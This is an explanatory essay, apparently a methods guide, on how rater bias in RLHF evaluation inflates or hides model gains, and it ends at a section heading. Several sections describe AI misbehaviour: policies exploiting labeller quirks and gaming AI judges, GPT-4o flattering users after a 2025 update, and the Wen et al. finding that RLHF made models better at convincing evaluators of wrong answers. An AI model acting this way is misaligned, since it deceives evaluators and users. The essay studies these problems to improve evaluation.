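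Set-up bias is harder to avoid because a careful developer keeps the set-up constant. A policy can exploit any feature of an answer that a particular screen or guideline makes attractive, though not the order of the answers, which it doesn't control. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that annotation conditions change a rater's state during the work, and that the resulting distortion carries over into the reward model. If tired people prefer answers that are easy to skim, for example, evaluators who work the same long shifts will prefer them too.

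### The summariser that copied

The best-documented case involving human labellers is a 2019 project in which Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Scale AI's freelancers supplied 60,000 labels for each main model, and the same workforce did the final evaluation with the same instructions. Each comparison covered summaries of 1,024 texts, and a majority vote of three labellers decided the result for each text.

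| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained summariser beats human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Trained summariser beats supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Trained summariser beats the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| First three sentences beat human-written summaries | 97% | 89% |

(The supervised model had learned to imitate human-written summaries and had no preference training.)

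Majority voting makes these margins look wider than they were in the individual votes. If the three labellers vote independently, with the same odds on every text, a summariser that gets 88% of individual votes wins 96% of majorities, and one that gets 75% wins 84%. Shares of 88% and 75% would still be very large leads over human writers.

The trained summariser achieved its gains mostly by copying. It reproduced whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. It showed some skill in choosing what to copy. It began with the first three words of the source for 28% of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "so". But the language model it started from also skipped these openings, so Ziegler and colleagues couldn't establish that the reward model had learned anything subtler than to favour copying.

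They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people who had trained it. High win rates showed that the policy had learned what Scale's labellers rewarded, but not that the labellers had rewarded the right thing. Training also rewarded the policy for exploiting any quirks in the labelling. They printed samples from their models so that readers could judge the quality.

The row about the first three sentences is the most useful check in the table. Taking a text's opening sentences requires no labels or training, yet labellers preferred them to human-written summaries even more often than they preferred the trained model's summaries. The labellers therefore favoured copied text before any policy learned to exploit that preference. After 60,000 labels, the trained summariser still did worse than this rule on both datasets.

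Most of this bias probably came from the labeller pool and the way the task was set up. The instructions didn't mention copying, and Ziegler and colleagues say that rapid data collection made it harder to catch labellers who mainly checked for copying. New freelancers given the same instructions and schedule would quite likely have made the same choices.

### How far the labellers were wrong

Copied sentences have the advantage of usually being true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and counted those that made only statements the source supported. The trained summariser met this standard on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, and the supervised model on 8 and 19. The supervised model often failed because it had swapped names or run separate sentences together. The researchers were uneasy about reporting their own ratings and did so nowhere else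 in the paper.

If labellers always chose the accurate summary when only one was accurate, and otherwise split evenly, they would prefer the trained summariser to the supervised model on 80% of Reddit posts and 67% of news articles. The reported figures are 97% and 80%, so accuracy could account for somewhat more than half of the trained summariser's margin above 50% on each dataset. The rest may reflect better coverage, greater length or the labellers' liking for copied text. These are rough estimates because they are based on 30 summaries per model.

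This doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries, which the team didn't check for accuracy. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues found much of the answer for news. Their trained labellers also preferred an article's first three sentences to its human-written summary, rating them 6.23 and 5.54 out of 7 on average. The researchers read the 20 cases, out of 143, in which the copied sentences won by at least three points, and found the labellers' judgements reasonable. Thirteen of the 20 human-written summaries omitted a key point, and 10 included information that wasn't in the article. The summaries were "highlights" from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

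That is good evidence that human-written news summaries were a poor standard for comparison, though the researchers examined only the cases where the copied sentences won most clearly. The copied sentences were also 50% longer, and adjusting for length lowered their score to 5.68, removing about four fifths of their lead. Whether the labellers were right therefore depends mainly on how long the developer wanted the summaries to be.

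For Reddit, later evidence counts against the 2019 labellers, who had preferred the first three sentences to human-written summaries 97% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers in their 2020 project rated simple copying poorly on Reddit posts. Length may explain part of the reversal, because the 2019 summaries were 55 to 75 tokens long, while the 2020 team kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48. But different, better-trained labellers reached nearly the opposite verdict on the same kind of text, as one would expect if the first group had a bias of its own.

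The 2020 labellers do not seem to have had a separate standard of this kind, since in the project's main evaluation they agreed with researchers as often as they agreed with each other, 73% of the time.

### Which comparisons are affected

Biased raters inflate a model's win rate only if their bias favours that model over its rival. The table applies the Bradley–Terry formula to a new model's lead over a rival, again with invented numbers. A negative bias gap means the bias favours the rival.

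| Comparison | True gap | Bias gap | Own labellers | Unbiased evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy and its starting model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 73% | 60% |
| The same, with half the penalty on drift | 0.8 | 1.2 | 88% | 69% |
| Two methods that exploit the bias equally | 0.1 | 0 | 52% | 52% |
| Two methods, the worse one exploiting it more | 0.1 | −0.3 | 45% | 52% |
| A policy with an extra penalty on length | 0.4 | −0.6 | 45% | 60% |

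A model's own labellers are likely to overstate its gains most when the rival has had no preference training, because only the model has learned what they like. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 comes from such a comparison. But an untrained rival can have the feature the labellers favour by accident, as the first three sentences of a news article did, and then the bias helps the rival too.

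Stronger optimisation increases the overstatement. In the simple model above, halving β doubles both gains and raises the overstatement from 13 points to 19. In practice, quality may well stop improving before the bias stops growing, because a short summary can only be so accurate. If the true gap stayed at 0.4 while the bias gap grew to 1.2, the labellers would report a win rate of 83% and unbiased evaluators would still report 60%. Kaufmann and colleagues list exploiting errors in human judgement among the debated dangers of RLHF, and a policy that learns to make wrong answers convincing would widen the bias gap further.

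Two methods trained on the same labels are safer to compare if they exploit the labellers' bias to the same degree, but they may not. Ziegler and colleagues trained one summariser directly from labellers' choices and gave another supervised training on human-written summaries first. Each used 60,000 labels from the same workforce. Labellers preferred the first on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. It copied whole sentences 71% and 98% of the time, respectively, compared with 6% and 30% for the second. Part of its lead was justified, because it was also more accurate when the researchers checked the summaries; the second was accurate on 11 Reddit posts and 20 news articles. How much each summariser copied depended heavily on its training before labellers were involved.

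Small differences between methods can also come from luck in training. On Reddit, the summariser trained on 60,000 labels beat a version trained on 15,000 on 79% of posts, but beat one trained on 30,000 on only 40%. Ziegler and colleagues attribute such reversals to noise. When one method beats another by a few points, luck may be a bigger concern than bias until the developer has repeated the training.

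Labellers can also understate a gain. If they like long answers, for example, a penalty on length can make the policy's answers better by the intended standard but less attractive to the labellers. In the last row of the table, a policy that should win 60% of comparisons by the intended standard wins only 45%. A developer who trusts the labellers will drop this policy, so the gain may never be reported.

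### Recent cases with human feedback

In April 2025, ChatGPT's users helped both train and evaluate an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. OpenAI then tested the new model on a small number of users and looked at the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it on 25 April because the users in the test seemed to like it.

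OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The people in the trial could have shared this preference even if their ratings hadn't trained the model, since it may be common among users. The experts instead judged the model by OpenAI's written rules, which discourage flattery.

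The case doesn't isolate the effect of using the same labellers, because OpenAI thought several changes had combined to weaken its main reward signal, and its other behaviour tests had also looked good. It published no win rates, so the size of the overstatement is unknown. But the same pool supplied part of the reward and part of the evaluation, and the evaluation missed a fault that became obvious within days.

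Public leaderboards create a similar risk if developers train on votes or conversations from the site that will rank them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) tested this for Chatbot Arena (now Arena). The researchers trained three versions of a model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data from Arena. Their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena users were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the versions trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the one trained without it.

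The researchers took this as a sign of gains specific to Arena. That is plausible, but MMLU tests something very different from chatting, so a model could get better at answering Arena's users without improving on MMLU. Repeated prompts may also have helped, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. GPT-4o also voted in place of humans. The 26-point rise therefore combines real improvement, familiarity with the questions and adaptation to taste, in unknown proportions.

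### Measuring the effect with AI judges

AI judges make a controlled experiment much cheaper. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, then compared these "students" in pairs. The judges for each pair were the two models that had written the students' training answers.

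A student's favouritism score is its win rate under its own judge minus its average win rate under both judges, divided by that average. A pair's score is the mean of its two students' scores. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own judge and 40% under the other, the pair's score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. The table gives averages over two sets of test questions.

| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
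|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the two judges are equally biased, a score of 27.9% means that each adds about 14 points to its own student's win rate. The closeness to the 13 points in the invented example is a coincidence, but it suggests that the example was plausible. The bias was worse on subjective questions, and it grew with the share of the training data that the judge's model had written.

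The scores near zero are harder to interpret. They could mean that GPT-4o and Llama judged fairly, or that they have similar preferences, because the measure detects only differences between judges. If both favour the same style, both will reward it in either student, and the score will stay near zero however strong the bias is. Comparing two groups of people who worked under the same guidelines would have the same limitation. It would reveal personal and pool bias but miss any bias the guidelines caused.

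The experiment also differs from preference training because the students imitated answers written by the judges' models, whereas labellers usually choose between answers that a model has written. Imitation probably passes on more of a judge's style than choices do, so the 14 points may overstate the effect in RLHF. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used a setting closer to RLHF, training small models on school mathematics with an AI judge's approval as the reward. The judge accepted more of their answers to new problems (91% instead of 57% in one case), but there was no detectable gain in accuracy.

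Developers who use an AI judge as a reward differ in whether they also evaluate with it. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) used the same judge to supply the reward and to score the held-out examples, and acknowledges that the judge had not yet been compared with people or with other judges. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026), a study of job search, takes more care over what it calls "trainer-evaluator inflation". It used a Qwen model for the reward during training, and a Llama model with a separate scoring guide for the main evaluation. Changing both the rater and the instructions could also expose set-up bias.

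Some gains remain when a different judge scores the model. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports an improvement of 0.069 with the original family of judges and 0.129 when Claude Opus 4.8, from a different company, scored the same tasks. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people who had played no part in the reward compared a trained model with its starting version on 150 prompts. One of them preferred the trained model 77 times and the starting version 15 times, and called the other 58 ties. Both checks are small, the first covering only 12 tasks, but both found an improvement with judges that hadn't been used to improve the model.

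## Testing a model with raters who supplied no training labels

A developer who suspects that a model has only learned its labellers' tastes can test it with people whose labels it wasn't trained on. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT in two ways. It had new people compare the finished models' outputs, and it measured how well reward models predicted the choices of labellers they hadn't learned from.

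### New people judge InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired separate evaluators from the vendors that had supplied the training labellers. These held-out evaluators had produced no training data and did not take the screening test. They used the same labelling website and judged answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training.

Both groups of raters compared each model's answers with those of the same baseline, a version of the largest GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written answers. The held-out evaluators preferred the InstructGPT models' answers about as often as the training labellers did, and both groups chose plain GPT-3's answers far less often. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the InstructGPT models "aren't simply overfitting to the preferences of our training labelers".

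Of the sources of bias described in the previous section, using new raters removes only personal quirks and any effect of the screening test. Nearly all the bias from recruitment, guidelines and interface remains. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and acknowledge that the model also reflects their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and answered labellers' questions.

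"About the same rate" is also consistent with a modest difference. The paper's main win rates have margins of error of 3 or 4 points. If the held-out figures are about as precise, the difference between the groups is uncertain by 4 to 6 points. In the previous section's invented example, switching to new people from the same pool lowered the win rate from 73% to 71%. Detecting a two-point drop like that would take about 7,900 comparisons per group.

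The choice of comparison model probably made the test easier to pass. That model was trained on the training labellers' answers to nearly 13,000 prompts, so it may have learned some of the same traits as InstructGPT. Any bias in favour of those traits would then have helped both models.

### Predicting labellers the reward model has never seen

For the other test, the researchers split their training labellers into five groups. They trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn and repeating every run three times. The reward models predicted the left-out labellers' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training groups.

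The 2.8-point gap is larger than the margins of error (0.9 and 0.4), so the reward models learned something specific to the raters whose labels trained them. The effect was small, because guessing would score 50% and the models kept seven eighths of their advantage over guessing when tested on new raters. But all five groups had passed the same screening test and worked on the same project, so the result shows little beyond the effect of raters' individual habits.

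Geva and colleagues studied three datasets in which annotators wrote the examples, and found much larger gaps in two of them. They also showed that a model can exploit information about the annotator, since adding the writer's identity to each example raised accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 points. A model could often identify the writer from the text alone, especially if the writer was prolific. For the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, it reached an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms.

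Choosing between answers reveals much less about a person than writing does, which is probably much of the reason InstructGPT's gap was so small. The prompts could still have identified some labellers, because labellers wrote about a fifth of the prompts used to train the reward model.

### Why a small accuracy gap can become a large one

A reward model's accuracy measures how well it ranks ordinary answers. Training a policy against the reward model then pushes the policy toward unusual answers that score highly, so a feature that rarely affected the rankings can end up in every answer.

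Suppose that in 6% of ordinary pairs, one answer hedges and the other doesn't, and that the reward model always scores the hedged answer higher. Training labellers choose the hedged answer in 80% of these pairs, but held-out evaluators choose it in 33%. On the other 94% of pairs, the reward model agrees with each group 72% of the time. Its overall accuracy is then 72.5% against the training labellers' choices and 69.7% against the held-out evaluators', almost exactly the InstructGPT figures.

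Suppose we train a policy against this reward model until it hedges in every answer, then compare it with an old model that never hedges. If the answers are otherwise equally good, training labellers will prefer the new model 80% of the time and held-out evaluators 33%. The reward model's accuracy differed by 3 points between the two groups, but their preference rates for the new model differ by 47 points, and the groups disagree about which model is better.

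InstructGPT's held-out evaluators judged the trained policies directly and reported nothing like this. Their judgments are therefore better evidence than the five-group test, which did not evaluate any policy.

Research on other reward models also suggests that accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to how well a reward model works in later use. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that call for different preferences. The highest accuracy was 69.97% for choosing between two answers, but only 49.27% for picking the best from a longer list, which is closer to what a policy does when it searches for a high score. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, cites a study of personalised preferences in which the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.31. Ignoring ties, this means the more accurate of two reward models led to the better policy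 only 54% to 66% of the time.

### Evaluators from different groups

Raters who supplied no training labels can rank models differently depending on their demographic group. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK talked to pairs of anonymous models and chose between them. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups.

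Some of this movement is chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. Chance is less likely to explain why age mattered about twice as much as politics or ethnicity. (The researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to participants like these, so they have an interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.) About three quarters of the InstructGPT labellers who answered OpenAI's survey were under 35. If the held-out evaluators were equally young, their ratings could not have shown whether older users shared the labellers' preferences.

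Such differences can carry over into trained models. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 Americans and Germans, and models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) is more encouraging. It trained a model to predict how offensive people find a text, leaving out several groups, including Brazilians and people over 50, and concludes that the model can generalise to groups it hasn't seen. But that model was built to take people's backgrounds into account, unlike an ordinary reward model.

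When a test changes both the audience and the material, a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes models that predict which of two jokes people prefer. One trained on Reddit data scored 83% on Reddit jokes, but only 51% and 52% on two other datasets, barely better than guessing. Reddit's users may have an unusual sense of humour, or the jokes themselves may have been different.

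### Designing a better test

Training labellers and held-out evaluators should judge the same pairs of answers in the same weeks. No rater should know which model wrote which answer, and the left-right order of the answers should be random.

The best time to form the groups is at the start of the project. A team that needs 40 labellers can recruit and screen 80, then randomly choose who will supply training labels and who will only evaluate. The groups then differ only by chance and by the work they later do. The evaluators need the same amount of practice as the labellers, on comparisons that never enter the training data. They also need their own chat room, or they may pick up the labellers' habits.

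This comparison still can't reveal a bias that both groups share. The team therefore needs a second arm, in which people from a different source judge the same pairs under rewritten guidelines. If the win rate falls, either change could be responsible. An extra group that comes from the new source but uses the old guidelines can separate them:

| Group | Source | Guidelines | A win rate lower than in the row above suggests |
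|---|---|---|---|
| Training labellers | Original vendor | Original | – |
| Held-out evaluators | Original vendor | Original | The labellers' individual quirks |
| Outside evaluators | New source | Original | Bias from recruitment |
| Other outside evaluators | New source | Rewritten | Bias from the guidelines |

The new guidelines have to describe the same intended standard in different words and with different examples. If they describe a different standard, a lower win rate shows only that the raters applied a different standard. A team that suspects its screen layout affects the ratings can also change the layout in the last row, or add another group of raters.

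OpenAI tried something like the last row with *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a model trained to search the web and write answers with references. The researchers worried that their detailed criteria might not match what real users want, so for one evaluation they hired new contractors who had never seen those criteria and gave them minimal instructions. These contractors preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. Under the original criteria, evaluators preferred the model's answers to those written by people using the same web browser 56% of the time. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure bias, because the comparison answers changed along with the evaluators.

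Nakano and colleagues trusted the 69% result less. Removing the references to make the answers look more like Reddit's made facts hard to check, and raters could still recognize the model's answers by their style. Many questions on Reddit had attracted only a few low-effort answers. Minimal instructions also made it harder to know what the contractors were rewarding. This is a good reason to rewrite guidelines at full length instead of shortening them.

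### Noisy evaluators can look like unbiased ones

New evaluators may make more mistakes than experienced labellers. Random mistakes pull a win rate toward 50%, which is also what happens when a bias in the new model's favour disappears. Suppose the new model should win 73% of comparisons, but evaluators mark the wrong answer 10% of the time:

0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 27% = 68.4%

If the developer's own labellers are careful and report 73%, the developer could mistake this drop of nearly five points for evidence that those labellers were biased.

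Agreement within each group helps to tell the two explanations apart. Evaluators who slip independently 10% of the time will agree with each other on 82% of comparisons. If each comparison has an answer that the group would choose on a careful reading, the team can correct for the slips:

corrected lead = observed lead / √(2 × agreement rate − 1)

The lead is the win rate minus 50 points. Here, dividing the observed lead of 18.4 points by the square root, 0.8, gives a corrected lead of 23 points, so the win rate is 73% again. If the corrected win rates of the two groups still differ, mistakes alone don't explain the gap.

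The correction can also work in the other direction. InstructGPT's held-out evaluators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, and its training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If the training labellers gave a model a win rate of 70%, held-out evaluators with the same underlying preferences should have given it about 72%. Equal win rates could therefore hide a small bias among the training labellers. This estimate assumes that both groups judged equally hard comparisons and that every disagreement was a mistake. Where people disagree because their tastes differ, the correction overstates the model's lead, so a report should also give the uncorrected figure.

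Agreement between the groups is worth measuring too. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing AI systems on the languages Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, will report Krippendorff's alpha within its volunteers and across the volunteers and any outside academics. If InstructGPT's two groups applied the same standard, a person from one should have agreed with a person from the other on about 75% of comparisons. A much lower figure would mean that the groups preferred different answers, even if they gave the models identical win rates.

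### How many comparisons, and from how many people

Suppose a team wants to know whether a win rate of 70% among its labellers falls to 65% among held-out evaluators. The usual formula for two independent groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The formula gives about 1,370 comparisons per group.

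Fewer pairs are needed if both groups judge the same ones, because a pair with an obvious winner is easy for both groups to judge. When people from different groups agree 75% of the time, about 780 shared pairs are enough.

Both figures treat every judgement as independent, but one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which is the factor by which the sample has to grow:

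design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's judgements are. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of chatbots that yield to false medical claims, applies the same formula to items grouped by medical question, with 48 items per question.

A ρ of 0.02 sounds negligible. With a 70% average, it means that individual evaluators' long-run win rates typically differ from the average by about 6.5 points. The effect on the independent-groups design is large:

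| Comparisons per evaluator | Design effect | Comparisons per group | Evaluators per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1,370 | 1,370 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1,620 | 162 |
| 50 | 1.98 | 2,720 | 55 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 4,090 | 41 |

With fewer than 28 evaluators per group, no number of comparisons would be enough, because extra comparisons would measure those evaluators' preferences more precisely without showing whether other evaluators would agree. Having the groups judge the same pairs doesn't help with this.

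Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a similar result for training. They bound the difference between a reward model's error on its training data and its error across the wider population. Collecting more labels from a fixed number of raters never brings the bound to zero, but adding raters does. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when each label comes from a new rater. They accept that this is often impractical.

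Experiments also support using more raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised the number of raters needed from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech systems for Indian languages, rankings usually became stable with 100 to 200 raters. With only one held-out person, the result can depend heavily on who that person is. In OpenBookQA, Geva and colleagues found that accuracy on a single writer's questions ranged from 13.5 points below accuracy on a random selection to 8.2 points above it.

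A small test that finds no significant difference between the two groups of raters is weak evidence that the training labellers are unbiased. With 300 independent comparisons per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 points, so the test could miss a substantial overstatement of the model's quality. The team should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then report the range of gaps consistent with its data.

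### The case for keeping known raters

New evaluators cost money to find and train, and at first nobody knows how good they are. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small to make close communication easier. Changing evaluators between models can also distort a comparison, as can drift in the evaluators' standards.

Ruan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, give a statistical argument for keeping raters with a track record. Their method, developed at the games company Roblox and the University of California, Berkeley, uses experts' past labels to estimate each rater's error rates. It then works back from the raters' new labels to the result the experts would probably have given. With a single rater, the calculation is:

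corrected win rate = (reported win rate − f) / (h − f)

Here h is how often the rater chooses the new model when an expert would, and f is how often the rater chooses it when an expert would choose the old one. If Ana's record gives h = 90% and f = 30%, and she reports a win rate of 66%, the corrected win rate is 60%.

Ruan and colleagues tested HERO on defects in AI-generated 3D objects, with three raters labelling each object. By the experts' standard, about 24% of the objects had the defect. The raters' majority vote gave an estimate of 11% and HERO gave 29%, so the error fell from 13 points to about 5. HERO's estimates varied more from sample to sample but were still more accurate overall. A team can't make this correction for a new rater with no record.

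The method assumes that raters' error rates carry over to the new model's output and that their mistakes are independent once the expert's answer is known. Ruan and colleagues consider the first assumption mild but acknowledge that it may not always hold. It is likely to fail when the same raters' labels trained the new model, because training moves the model toward answers they wrongly like. Suppose Ana's h has risen to 95% on the new answers and her f to 50%. If experts would prefer the new model 60% of the time, she will report 77%, and a correction based on her old record will make the estimate slightly worse, at 78%. If many raters share her weakness, their mistakes aren't independent either.

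A developer can address this by having experts label a random sample of the new comparisons and updating each rater's record. It could also keep a permanent panel of trained evaluators who have known error rates and never supply training labels, so they would not directly shape the model. Training labellers could still do the frequent, cheap comparisons during development, with the panel reserved for results the developer intends to publish.

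A panel of raters who supplied no training labels is easy to compromise. Nakano and colleagues collected many comparisons to evaluate versions of WebGPT and choose settings, then used them to train the reward model rather than waste them. That was sensible for their purpose, but raters are no longer held out once their judgements are used for training. Even if a developer keeps the panel's labels out of the training data, repeatedly choosing the version the panel prefers will gradually fit the model to the panel.

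### What a report should state

Readers can judge a published win rate only if they know how the developer obtained it. The most useful details are these:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether any evaluator supplied training labels, including for earlier versions | Their tastes may already be in the model |
| Where evaluators came from, and how the team screened and trained them | A shared source can mean a shared bias |
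| The guidelines and screen, and any differences from those used in training | The set-up can favour the trained model |
| What the rival model learned from | A rival trained on the same people's work may share the advantage |
| The number of evaluators and the comparisons each one judged | A few people can't stand in for many |
| Each group's win rate and the difference between them, with margins that allow for repeated judgements by the same people | "About the same" can hide several points |
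| Agreement within and between groups, before any filtering | Noise can look like the absence of bias |
| How ties counted | Counting a tie as half a win gives a different rate from leaving it out |

Disclosures about a human evaluation can include its weaknesses. The plan for *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* states that its volunteers are supporters of the project and describes this as a real form of selection bias. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which presents a measure of whether a simplified legal text keeps its meaning, includes a completed questionnaire about its human evaluation. The questionnaire covers the number of evaluators, their expertise, whether they were paid and whether the researchers already knew them. There were five, all paid experts. The questionnaire also gives the statistical power of the comparison between the two best measures as 0.33, or about a one-in-three chance of detecting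 the difference the researchers were looking for.

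## Checking preference results against facts, experts, users and AI judges

Held-out evaluators can't expose a weakness that most people share, because they have it too. If nearly everyone trusts a confident tone, or has too little time to check a long program, a policy that exploits this will persuade new evaluators as easily as the original ones. To detect the problem, a developer needs evidence that doesn't rest on another quick human judgement.

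### When new evaluators are fooled too

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared evaluators' judgments of a model's answers with the answers' actual correctness on two tasks with known solutions. In the first, a model read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote Python programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. For each task, evaluators judged output on 250 questions from the versions of the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced it.

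None of the training rewards came from these evaluators. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, and another on earlier judgements of similar arguments by people with no time limit. For programming, the policy received a reward if its program passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

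| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval is the share of answers that evaluators thought correct. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, and in the second row the evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

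The students don't seem to have been lazy, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But its wrong programs were harder to read, so students had to rely on the three to five tests they each wrote, and a wrong program could pass all of them.

Suppose a model is right half the time both before and after training, and evaluators approve 70% of its right answers in both cases. If they approve 47% of its wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards, as in the first row, total approval rises from 58% to 70%, although the model is no more accurate.

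*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reviews the code and concludes that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the reading task, the software cut each story to 482 tokens during RLHF, so the policy usually couldn't have known the answer. The reward model saw none of the story. Under these conditions, a policy can do little except guess and argue well. Chandna et al. corrected these problems for the Arena reward model, and also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose with the reward.

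Wen and colleagues replied that shortened inputs are common in such training and that they had withheld the story to imitate people with no time to read it. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming models, for which only about 30% of the problem descriptions were shortened.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but better evidence that human evaluators can be misled. Whatever made the models persuasive, people who had supplied none of the training labels approved of them more often and didn't notice that they were no more accurate. A model rewarded for correctness itself did become more accurate, and it misled people far less often when it was wrong.

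### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found one such weakness by varying the tone of answers. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for quality, another marked errors and a third rated assertiveness. To estimate the true errors, the researchers marked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

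Crowdworkers missed some factual errors whatever the tone, but they missed more in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in answers with no instruction about tone, while the crowdworkers reported more. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness also correlated with quality scores (0.68), though good answers may simply sound more confident.

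Ordinary quality control would not have caught this. An earlier experiment in the same paper included planted answers to different requests. Crowdworkers gave these the lower rating more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly reading. They also agreed fairly well about factual errors, with an AC1 of 0.64.

Asking raters about accuracy separately helps only partly. Crowdworkers also marked the planted answers as less factual, although an answer to the wrong question can still be true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression that influences their other ratings. When people gave only an overall score, a refusal lowered it far more than a factual error did.

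### Facts: questions with a known answer

The most direct remedy is to test the model on questions that people have already answered carefully. People usually wrote these answer keys too, but under much better conditions than preference raters have. For the reading questions, three to five people with no time limit settled each answer. The programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each, while a student could write only a handful in ten minutes.

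A developer can mix such questions into a preference evaluation and report, alongside the win rate, how often each model was right and how often evaluators approved a wrong answer. If evaluators approve wrong answers more often but the model's accuracy stays flat, the model has only become more convincing. Small gains in accuracy are easy to miss, because with 250 questions the margin of error is about 6 points.

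Answer keys and tests measure only part of a response's quality. In the reading task, a correct choice counted as correct even if the model supported it with an invented quotation, and both versions of the model tended to invent evidence. The programming tests didn't measure readability, which got worse with training and would matter to a company maintaining the code.

The key also stops being a useful check if the developer uses it as the reward. The programming policy learned to pass easy tests, so passing them was no longer evidence that its programs worked. A developer who trains on automatic checks needs different checks for evaluation, just as one who trains on people's labels needs different labellers.

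Many requests, such as writing a condolence letter, have no answer key. A model's score in mathematics is weak evidence of whether it writes good condolence letters.

### Experts: blinded comparisons of professional work

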